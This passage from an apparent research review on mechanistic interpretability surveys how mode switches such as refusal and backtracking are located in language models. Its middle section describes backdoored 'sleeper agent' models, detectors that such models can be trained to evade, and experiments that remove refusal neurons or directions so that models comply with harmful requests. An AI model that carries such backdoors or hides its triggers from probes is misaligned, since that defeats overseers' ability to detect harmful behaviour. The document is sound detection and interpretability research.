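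The first word clearly triggers the mode, but it isn't clear whether it also keeps the mode going. The model may keep attending to "Okay" or rely on activity stored in the sentences that follow. Those sentences may also contain enough checking and doubt to sustain backtracking by themselves. A simple test would let the model write 100 tokens after "Okay", change only that word to "To", recompute the activations and let the model continue. If it still backtracks, the later words can sustain the mode. Making the same change after 5, 20 and 50 tokens would show when backtracking no longer depends on the opening word.

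### A refusal signal that drops before the answer

A signal for refusal can also last through a long stretch of reasoning and still not lead to a refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on last-layer activity at the final token to distinguish requests that a model refuses from those it answers. They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning.

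In several reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose gradually and then stayed high for much of the reasoning, at about the same level as in related models that reliably refuse. It fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed marker that ends the reasoning, and the model went on to comply. Models with stronger safety training showed little or no drop.

The high score may not mean that these models were in refusal mode until the last moment. Yin and colleagues took their refusal examples from harmful requests and their answering examples from ordinary conversations, so the probe could have learned partly to detect harmful subjects. That would keep the score high while a model was still reasoning about the request. They also trained the probe only at the final token, so its readings in the middle of the reasoning are less certain.

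They did intervene on the length of the reasoning by cutting it short and making the model answer at once. The drop was then smaller, and the model refused more often. So the answer depends on the length of the reasoning as well as on the request. To test the signal itself, one could remove it briefly in the middle of the reasoning and then let the model continue. If the score recovered, that would mean the model can rebuild the signal from the text or from stored activity.

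## Tests on networks with a planted switch

Timed tests can separate a trigger from a maintainer, but nobody can check the result in an ordinary trained network, because nobody knows which parts really control the mode. Different methods can also agree on a wrong answer. Lesions and noising, for example, both miss interchangeable detectors when researchers change only one part at a time. Researchers could detect errors of this kind in the hand-built ten-neuron network because its builders already knew which parts controlled the mode.

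Researchers can plant a switch, called a backdoor, by training a model to change its behaviour when a secret cue appears in the input. They then know the cue and the behaviour, but not which components connect them. If they build a network around a specified circuit, they know the components too. Papers on backdoors usually call the cue a "trigger", but it is a piece of text, unlike the triggers discussed so far, which are parts of a network.

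### Sleeper agents and defection probes

The best-known backdoored models are the "sleeper agents" that the AI company Anthropic trained in 2024. In one design, the model behaved normally when the year in the prompt was 2023 and harmfully when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the harmful behaviour.

Anthropic later built linear probes to predict when these models were about to "defect". Each probe used a direction given by the difference between the model's activity for "yes" and "no" answers to a general question, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous. Activity along this direction predicted defection with an auROC above 99%, although the yes/no examples contained neither the cue nor the harmful behaviour.

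The probes found activity that encodes the state, but that doesn't mean the direction has a special role in the switch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) relays the explanation that activity with and without the cue is so far apart that many directions separate the two. Suppose the averages of the two groups lie 256 units apart in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and activity varies with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Along a random direction, the averages typically differ by 1/√4096, or 1/64, of that distance, which is four standard deviations and enough for an auROC of about 0.998.

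Later tests used harder cases. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared detectors on a simple cue, a more complex contextual cue, and a model designed to evade detectors that read internal activity. Once the model had learned the simple cue well, all the detectors scored above 0.94. The paper also cites earlier work in which specially trained models defeated such detectors, so planted switches are not always easy to detect.

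*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studied how internal features interact in a small model that prints a hostile phrase after a cue. The features interacted more at the cue and at one token of the phrase than at most other tokens. This shows where in the text the switch has its effects, but not which components cause them.

### A cue that changes the language

The most detailed component-level studies use Gaperon, a family of English and French language models. Its developers included two harmless cues in the original training. One, a sequence of three Latin words, makes the model continue English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German.

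In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved in the switch in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared each real cue with ten fake ones of the same length, to avoid picking out heads that respond to any odd Latin phrase. They inserted each head's average activity with the real cue into runs with a fake cue, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation. They then repeated the search without cues, comparing English prompts with prompts already in the target language.

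Between three and six of the top ten heads for the cue were also in the top ten for ordinary language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. The planted switch therefore seems to use components that the model already had for choosing its language.

Removing the shared heads made German text much less probable than removing the same number of random heads. This happened both after the German cue and after ordinary German text, so these heads help to produce German regardless of what prompted it, as executors would. For French, in the two larger models, removing the shared heads had no significantly greater effect than removing random heads. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default for models trained on so much of it. Redundant heads could also explain the result.

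The cue detectors are probably in earlier layers than the three French heads that stood out in both searches in the 8-billion-parameter model. Those heads are in layers 27 and 30 of 32, but information about the cue came together in the first quarter of the network.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French switch in the same model from input to output. They corrupted the cue, restored the normal activity of one part at a time, and measured how far the scores of French words recovered relative to English ones. In layers 3 to 6, no single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, while the top ten together restored 20 to 25%, so a group of heads detects the cue. The effects were close to zero when the cue's tokens were in a random order.

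These heads pass the signal to the last token of the prompt. The ordinary units in the final layer are executors that turn the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring their output alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

Between these stages, probes trained to distinguish French from English mostly classified the activity as English, even though the model was about to produce French. Kulumba and colleagues propose that the signal travels at right angles to the model's usual direction for French. This is uncertain because they also found that the usual direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. A safer conclusion is that a probe for an upcoming behaviour can miss the signal that causes it.

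They also report that corrupting the last token's activity at any layer stops the switch. Late in the network this is nearly inevitable, because the model computes its next word from that token. Corrupting the cue's other tokens from layer 28 onwards had little effect, which is more informative because it implies that the signal had left them by then.

The choice of corruption affects the early-stage results most. Replacing the cue with random noise produced garbled text in six of ten samples, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests with common English words instead. Restoring the last token at layer 3 then recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% under noise. For the final layer's units, the results with noise and with words differed by no more than about three points.

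Neither study tests for a maintainer. Kulumba and colleagues score only the next token, and Lasnier and colleagues remove heads and measure the effect on text already in the target language. Deleting the cue after a few words of French and rerunning the model would show whether those words alone keep it writing French.

### Features that detect the cue without controlling the switch

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) then split Gaperon's activity into features with sparse autoencoders. They scored each feature as a cue detector with F1, which combines the share of the feature's activations that occur at the cue with the share of cues that activate the feature. A perfect detector scores 1. They then removed selected features when the prompt contained the cue, and added single features when it didn't.

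The table gives the French results for three of the autoencoders, all trained on the 8-billion-parameter model. "Attention" means the output of a layer's attention heads.

| Location | F1 of best detector | French without the cue, feature added | French with the cue, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | 1.00 | 1% | No drop |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% → 3% |
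| Residual stream, layer 31 | 0.32 | At most 3% | 71% → 77% |

In these tests, the attention feature identifies the cue perfectly but has almost no effect on the output language. The layer-15 residual features carry a signal that the switch depends on, and adding one of them can trigger the switch. By layer 31, the best feature mostly promotes common French words. It tracks the choice of language, but removing it and the other candidates doesn't reverse that choice.

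These are among the strongest results from a large search, and the comparison is between removing the features and the autoencoder's full reconstruction, not with removing random features. One would expect silencing a gate to restore normal English, but a fall in French doesn't prove that this happened.

Removing and adding features can give different results, as they did for German. Removing the selected features at layer 15 reduced the rate of German output after the cue from 92% to zero. But when Antoun and colleagues added such features to ordinary English prompts, layer by layer, the network produced German at most 1% of the time. They attribute this low rate to the small amount of German in the training data.

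That can't be the whole explanation, because a single direction can make the model write German. One feature from an autoencoder trained without any examples of the cue did so on 93% of ordinary prompts. The features linked to the cue may be necessary but work only alongside other activity, while this feature may act closer to the executors.

### Backdoors added by fine-tuning

Other studies add a backdoor to a finished model by training it a little further. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) described itself as the first attempt to reverse engineer such a mechanism, and concluded that the ordinary units in each layer mattered most. More recent work has focused on attention heads.

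In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied three backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, in which a cue in the prompt made the model mislabel news stories, give a fixed refusal, or comply with harmful requests. To find the heads involved, they averaged each head's activity over prompts with the cue and substituted that average when the model ran on prompts without it. Removing about 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate, the share of prompts with the cue that produce the planted response, by over 90%. In Llama-2-7B, that would be about 31 of the 1,024 heads.

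They also combined the average outputs of the selected heads into one direction. Adding it at a single point raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% without the cue, and subtracting it could reduce the rate to 0.39% with the cue. The heads therefore seem to act as a trigger, supplying a signal that can start the planted response. Once started, a fixed sentence may continue from its own opening words, so the result doesn't identify a component that maintains the response.

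The headline result compares the damaged model with the intact one, not with a model that has had random heads removed. Attack success is also a narrow measure. If it counts only the exact planted refusal, a model that still refuses in slightly different words will appear to have stopped refusing.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports much larger effects from single heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, making one head in a critical layer spread its attention evenly reduced attack success by 38.2 to 60.2%, depending on the cue. The 3% in Gaperon isn't directly comparable because it measures a head's sufficiency rather than its necessity, and the two can differ widely when several heads must act together.

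In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for whole groups of components by training a mask that switches each component on or off. In Llama-3.1-8B with a planted refusal, switching off 0.42% of the neurons lowered attack success from 100% to 0% on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.4% on other kinds. In Qwen3-8B, switching off 0.18% lowered it from 98.8% to 1.2% on familiar kinds.

The models' normal answers also returned. In Llama, word overlap with reference answers on prompts with the cue rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the original model's 50.1%. This recovery would fit a detector, trigger or gate better than an executor. But the mask's training rewarded normal answers to prompts with the cue, so the search could have found an edit that repairs the model without finding the parts that normally operate the switch.

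*SafeSeek* contains a reason to suspect this. Yu and colleagues used a companion mask to look for a small set of neurons that could produce the planted refusal by themselves, and in Llama it kept about 1.7% of the model's neurons. The overlap between this set and the repaired network is also reported as 1.70%. At face value, these figures mean that nearly the whole sufficient set was still present in a network that had stopped giving the planted refusal. At most about an eighth of the neurons whose removal stopped the refusal could belong to that set. The more likely explanation seems to be that the two searches found mostly different parts, though Yu and colleagues interpret the small overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities.

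A random set of the same size would be a useful control, but it wouldn't test whether an optimised mask can find a repair almost anywhere. To test that, the researchers could restrict the search to layers that an interchange test had already ruled out. They did test a version of the method without a technique for training on-off masks. It removed only 0.10% of neurons, reduced attack success to zero and would have ranked best on attack success alone, but it also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to zero.

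### Benchmarks with a known circuit

Researchers can grade a method more strictly when they already know which components it should find. The tool Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so each step of the program has a known place in the network, but the weights look unlike those that training produces. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers with trained weights and known circuits. They are trained so that swapping activity inside the intended circuit has the effect expected from the program, and other components don't affect the output.

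When a network has a planted circuit, researchers can compare a method's answer directly with the true one. *InterpBench* found that ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, was substantially better than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a faster method that uses the network's gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection. *SafeSeek* also learns a mask, so subnetwork probing's weak result is a reason for caution about *SafeSeek*'s circuits, although its mask differs in detail from those tested in *InterpBench*.

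The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), mostly uses ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown. As *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains, it scores a circuit by its faithfulness to the full model. In its usual form, faithfulness is

F = [Y(C) − Y(∅)] / [Y(N) − Y(∅)]

where Y(N) is the performance of the full network, Y(C) is its performance when only the proposed circuit keeps its normal activity, and Y(∅) is its performance when no part does. In *MIB*'s initial comparison, attribution methods and learned masks did best. The benchmark has public leaderboards with a private test set, so the ranking can change as researchers submit new methods.

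A circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without matching the true circuit. Suppose the toy network has a spare food detector, D′, that can turn M on by itself, and a method proposes D, M, A, W and C as the circuit. These parts reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, so the circuit's faithfulness is 100%. But the true circuit is D, D′, M, A and W, so the method has missed one of the five parts, D′, and wrongly included C. The difference between scoring faithfulness and scoring the match to the true circuit may partly explain why learned masks do well on *MIB* but poorly on *InterpBench*, although the benchmarks also use different masks and networks.

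Neither benchmark appears to include a mode that outlasts its cue. *InterpBench* gives each network one algorithmic task, while the circuit tasks in *MIB*, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, score a single answer. A circuit for such a task may contain a gate, but the score doesn't depend on identifying it as a gate. The 2026 paper on language model agents comes closer, because it builds on *InterpBench* to test whether agents can explain what each component does. A benchmark for modes would also need timed tests, so that a method had to distinguish D from M as well as include both.

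### Planted switches and ordinary ones

Gaperon provides the best evidence that a planted switch can resemble an ordinary one. Its planted cues activate many of the heads that respond to ordinary French and German, and the final layer handles the planted signal much as it handles ordinary French. Many heads contribute to the switch, as in Frank's study of refusal. Both cues were planted during Gaperon's original training, which may have made it easier for them to share components with ordinary language processing. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing components in this way.

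However, a planted cue is usually a fixed phrase with one intended effect, whereas a model has to recognise a harmful request in many forms. That makes the planted condition easier to detect, and perhaps easier to separate from the rest of the network. In the sleeper agents, the difference in activity was large enough to show up along many unrelated directions. Switches that develop in ordinary training may be harder to detect.

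*SafeSeek* allows a more direct comparison because it applied the same kind of search to a planted refusal and to ordinary refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. When the search could switch off only neurons, it had to switch off similar numbers of them for both kinds of refusal.

| | Planted refusal | Ordinary refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons removed | 0.42% | 0.32% |
| Effect on familiar kinds of prompt | Planted refusals fell from 100% to 0% | Harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 96.1% |
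| Loss of accuracy, school mathematics | 0.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Loss of accuracy, general knowledge | 1.6 points | 5.5 points |

The planted switch was no smaller than the one for ordinary refusal, but removing it did less damage to other abilities. This suggests that ordinary refusal is harder to separate from the rest of the model, although the comparison is uncertain because the mask can make indirect repairs. Llama already refused requests before backdoor training, so researchers could test whether the two kinds of refusal share executors by removing each set of neurons and measuring the effect on the other kind.

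## Why interventions can disagree

Two interventions on the same component can give very different estimates of its importance. This happened in Gaperon when Kulumba and colleagues changed how they corrupted the cue. Results can conflict because the network compensates for a missing part, or because the intervention produces activity that never normally occurs or opens a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Even consistent results may fit more than one explanation.

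### Compensation by later layers

A lesion shows how the whole network behaves without a part, including any adjustments in later parts. Suppose part P adds 2 to the refusal logit. A later part, Q, subtracts 1 whenever P is active, and a backup part, R, adds 1 only when P is silent. The logit is normally 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and without P it is still 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. The lesion therefore doesn't change the logit, although direct attribution gives P a score of 2.

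McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both kinds of compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they compared direct attribution with the fall in the answer's logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct attribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

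When McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention heads in layer 20 pushed harder towards the answer, as R does. Most other attention layers barely changed. Many later layers of ordinary units, which had been pushing against the answer, pushed against it less, as Q does. On average, the compensation was only partial. Any compensation is surprising because the model was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network learns to work without them.

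Later layers can also oppose earlier ones even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's contribution. The cosine between adjacent layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, while random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

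The opposition also adjusts to an intervention. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they cancelled the contribution, the next layer sometimes added something similar in its place, especially early in the network. They caution that such large changes put the model in states it doesn't normally reach, and that the replacement may come from a separate repair mechanism. They also suggest this opposition may be one reason steering often needs a large dose. If so, a small dose could fail even along a direction the network uses.

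To check for compensation, a researcher can record the later parts during the lesion, then repeat the lesion with the parts that changed clamped at their normal values. With Q and R clamped, removing P lowers the logit from 1 to −1, which shows its full contribution of 2. Removing P and R together lowers the logit from 1 to 0, which shows that R acts as a backup for P. Clamping every later part would hide the effect of a trigger such as D in the toy network, which acts only through later parts. It is best to report the ordinary lesion as well, since only that result describes what the network does without P.

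### Activity that the network never produces

Interchange takes its values from real runs, but it can still combine them in an abnormal way. Suppose that the natural activity of two units always lies within a distance of 1 from their average, (0, 0). One run gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying only the first unit's value from the first run to the second produces (1, 1), which never occurs naturally because it is 1.41 from the average.

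In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that enough swaps of this kind will produce abnormal activity unless the natural range is a box with its sides parallel to the units' axes. They then tested three common methods on language models: shifting activity by a difference in means, replacing it with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping it along learned directions. With all three, the altered activity differed more from natural activity than natural samples differed from each other. Steering can change activity much more, and Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply a feature's activity by up to 15.

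Abnormal activity is harmless if the abnormality does not affect the rest of the network. An intervention that leaves the final output intact may still alter a layer in between, which matters if the researcher is making a claim about that layer. The more serious danger is that the intervention activates a pathway that plays no part in normal runs. The behaviour may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason, or change in ways that the experiment does not measure.

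The result can depend on what replaces a neuron's activity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test in which setting neurons to zero and resampling their activity led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. When results conflict, a researcher can measure how far each replacement moves the altered layer and later layers from their natural range, and give more weight to the result from the replacement that moves them less.

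Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by penalising moves away from the natural distribution of activity when they trained directions for swapping. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this made the activity less abnormal without making the swaps less accurate. They present the method as a first step. A simpler precaution is to swap a layer's whole activity at one token, because the layer actually produced that activity. It may still be an unusual match for the activity at other tokens.

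### Directions that open a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example of a direction that seems to control a network but has no role in its normal operation. The network receives a number x and has three hidden units with activities (x, 0, x). Its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃

so it simply returns x, by way of h₃. The unit h₁ also equals x but has no connection to the output. The unit h₂ has a connection but is always 0. The table shows what happens in a run with x = 1 when we copy activity from a run with x = 3.

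| Activity copied from the run with x = 3 | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h₁ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The direction in the last row measures the sum of h₁ and h₂, which is 1 in the first run and 3 in the second. To raise the sum from 1 to 3, the swap adds 1 to each unit. This turns on h₂, which adds 2 to the output. The direction therefore looks as effective as h₃, although copying the full values of both h₁ and h₂ doesn't change the output.

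This can happen even when the change is small. The swap moves the activity by √2, half the natural distance between the two runs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the general point that a swap along a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway even when it changes the activity by no more than the natural difference between the runs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that says Mary and John went shopping and stops just as John is giving some milk to somebody, the model continues with "Mary". They swapped activity between versions of the sentence that named Mary and John in a different order, to try to make the model prefer "John". They then measured the share of the logit gap between the two names that each swap removed. Previous research had found that the ordinary units in layer 8 contributed little to this task,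 and when Makelov and colleagues swapped all of them, the gap widened by 8%. Yet swapping activity along a single direction they had trained for this purpose removed 46.7% of the gap.

Such directions are easy to find because this layer has 3,072 units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the units' activity therefore have no effect on the layer's output, and any of them may vary with the names' order, as h₁ varies with x. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of their direction, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Results were more consistent in the residual stream just after this layer. Swapping all of it removed 123.6% of the gap, reversing the average preference, and swapping along a learned direction removed 140.7%.

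Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They also attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

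The small network example is open to dispute because, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge, rotating the axes used to describe its hidden activity can make the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. In a transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix the activity of different components, so it is meaningful to ask whether the units in layer 8 normally carry the signal. The swap of the whole layer suggests that they don't. So even if "illusion" is the wrong word, the learned direction is poor evidence that this layer plays a role.

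The best check is to compare the effect of swapping the direction with that of swapping the whole component at the same place, then remove any disconnected part of the direction and repeat the test. A somewhat larger effect from the direction is not decisive evidence against it. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the residual-stream direction Makelov and colleagues accepted also had a larger effect than the whole-stream swap. It is a much stronger warning if the direction has a large effect and the whole component has almost none.

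### Several explanations for one behaviour

An explanation can survive all these checks and still have equally good rivals. Consider a network with two inputs that should respond when exactly one of them is on. It has four units:

- P is on when only the first input is on.
- Q is on when only the second input is on.
- R is on when at least one input is on.
- S is on when both inputs are on.

The network responds when P + Q + R − S is greater than 0.5. P and Q alone give the right answer for every input, and so do R and S alone. Two circuits with no units in common therefore explain the behaviour perfectly, by different algorithms. Lesioning P, Q or R individually does not change the response, but lesioning S makes the network respond wrongly when both inputs are on, because R is then active with nothing to cancel it. S is therefore necessary in the full network, even though P and Q give the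 right answers when both R and S are removed.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested how often several explanations fit the same network. It used networks trained on simple logical functions, which were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's response to interventions, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of the same network.

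Complete searches are impossible in large models, but the problem still appears there. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that alternative sets of neurons are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. This may be because a small change is enough to switch the answer when the model is almost evenly split, and many sets of neurons can produce that change. Testing a proposed switch only on borderline prompts would then make it look less distinctive than it is.

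Whether a search looks for whole components or single neurons also affects which circuit it finds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two kinds of circuit. The same components appeared across examples of a task, and removing them did more damage than removing random ones. But many of them also appeared in the circuits for unrelated tasks. The neurons were more specific to each task but varied from one example to the next. A search for a mode switch could therefore return either components that are generally useful or neurons that matter for only a few prompts.

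A network may also use more than one mechanism for what researchers call a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different versions of a task can share few connections, and that a circuit found for one version can explain another poorly. It proposes grouping examples by how the model processes them, then looking for a circuit for each group.

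Rival explanations often predict different results for interventions that nobody has tried. Suppose we turn S on in the four-unit network while only the first input is on. The circuit with only R and S predicts that the response will stop, but the response continues because P is also active. If we remove S while both inputs are on, the circuit with only P and Q predicts no response, but the network responds. Each test rules out one of the small circuits, and an explanation that includes all four units passes both. If no feasible test can distinguish two explanations, a researcher should report both.

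### When no single direction controls refusal

Some switches are not controlled by any single part of the network. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested three candidate directions for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. On requests not used to find the directions, intervening on one direction changed 4% of refusals and intervening on another changed none. Intervening on the third reduced refusals only by making the text incoherent, so it did not switch the model from refusing to answering.

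These results suggest that many signals contribute to refusal in this model. Suppose the logit for refusal is −6 without any signals, and ten independent signals each add 1. With all ten, the logit is 4 and the model refuses 98% of the time. It still refuses 95% of the time with nine signals, but only 27% with five. Similarly, in Phi, intervening on one head had no detectable effect on refusals, but intervening on ten had a large effect. The three failed directions don't prove that refusal is distributed across many signals, because a different search might have found a direction that works, and compensation could have hidden an effect.

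A switch can be spread across many attention heads but still lie along one direction, so tests of heads and tests of directions can reach different conclusions that are both correct. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each head in OLMo-3-7B contributes specifically to the refusal direction. The leading head accounts for 11.7% of the heads' total and the top ten for 45%, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. Yet intervening on that one direction could eliminate refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction was only partly responsible, and intervening on it lowered refusals from 90% to 47.5%.

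A single direction can also combine several signals. Khindkar and Povarova compared the usual refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B with separate directions for two kinds of refusal. The cosine similarities were 0.68 and 0.24, and they interpret the usual direction as a mixture. If a researcher tests such a direction on only one kind of request, it may seem to control refusal in general when it mainly controls refusal of those requests.

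The result for GPT-OSS also limits what researchers can claim about the causes of its refusals. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson investigated which information affects refusal by swapping activity along a few directions between matched requests. This test only makes sense if changing activity along a few directions can alter refusal. In GPT-OSS, no such change affected refusal much while the text stayed coherent. A failed swap of harm-related activity there could mean that refusal doesn't depend on that information or that the swap was too narrow to affect refusal.

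The claim that refusals in GPT-OSS depend on harmfulness is therefore based on correlation, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. During the model's reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with a harm direction, compared with 0.13 for moral content unrelated to harm. A direction with no causal effect on refusals could be just as similar to the refusal direction.

In small tests on 7 and 10 requests, changing the model's written reasoning could reverse its decision, so the reasoning does affect refusal. Activity along the refusal direction also changed, but it changed at least as much along about one in five comparable random directions. It is still unclear whether the reasoning affects refusal through the refusal direction.

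### An order for the tests

Researchers can guard against most of these errors by following six steps when they assign a role to a component. The order of the steps saves work, because recording covers every component at once and later tests can focus on the candidates.

1. Record all the parts throughout matched runs in the two modes, and nominate those whose activity differs. A part with identical activity in both runs can't carry the difference between them, although the network may still need it to work. Weak or brief differences should stay on the list, because a trigger's activity can be both.

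2. Swap each candidate's activity between the runs, in both directions. An effect rules out the possibility that the part is a bystander, provided that the altered activity stays close to its natural range. Swaps between prompts that differ in topic but not in mode rule out parts that carry only the topic. For a direction, a swap of the whole component helps to rule out a dormant pathway.

3. Vary the time of the intervention, and remove the original cue before the late tests. If the mode continues after late silencing, and no backup has taken over, the part is not a maintainer. If the mode ends and does not return, the part is more than a trigger. The table of causal signatures at the start of this report gives the full pattern for each role.

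4. Test groups as well as single parts, including parts that had no effect alone. If a mode needs any two of three detectors, swapping one detector changes nothing in either run, so each looks like a bystander. Testing pairs rules out that mistake, and sampled Shapley values can help when there are too many groups to test. Random groups of the same size help to rule out general damage as the explanation for a large effect.

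5. Let the network produce its full behaviour, and count how often the mode occurs. This rules out parts that change an internal score without changing what the network does, as the early head in Gemma-2-2B may do. Checks of coherence and of unrelated tasks rule out interventions that stop the behaviour by breaking the network, like the third direction in GPT-OSS.

6. Predict the result of a new case before running it. This rules out explanations that fit only the original prompts, such as the directions that reversed "dog" and "cat" but failed on "fox" and "owl", and it can separate circuits that fit the earlier results equally well. For a refusal trigger, the prediction might be that a brief pulse will start a refusal of a new kind of request, and that silencing the part afterwards will not stop it. If the prediction fails, the researcher should limit the claim to the conditions in which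 it held.
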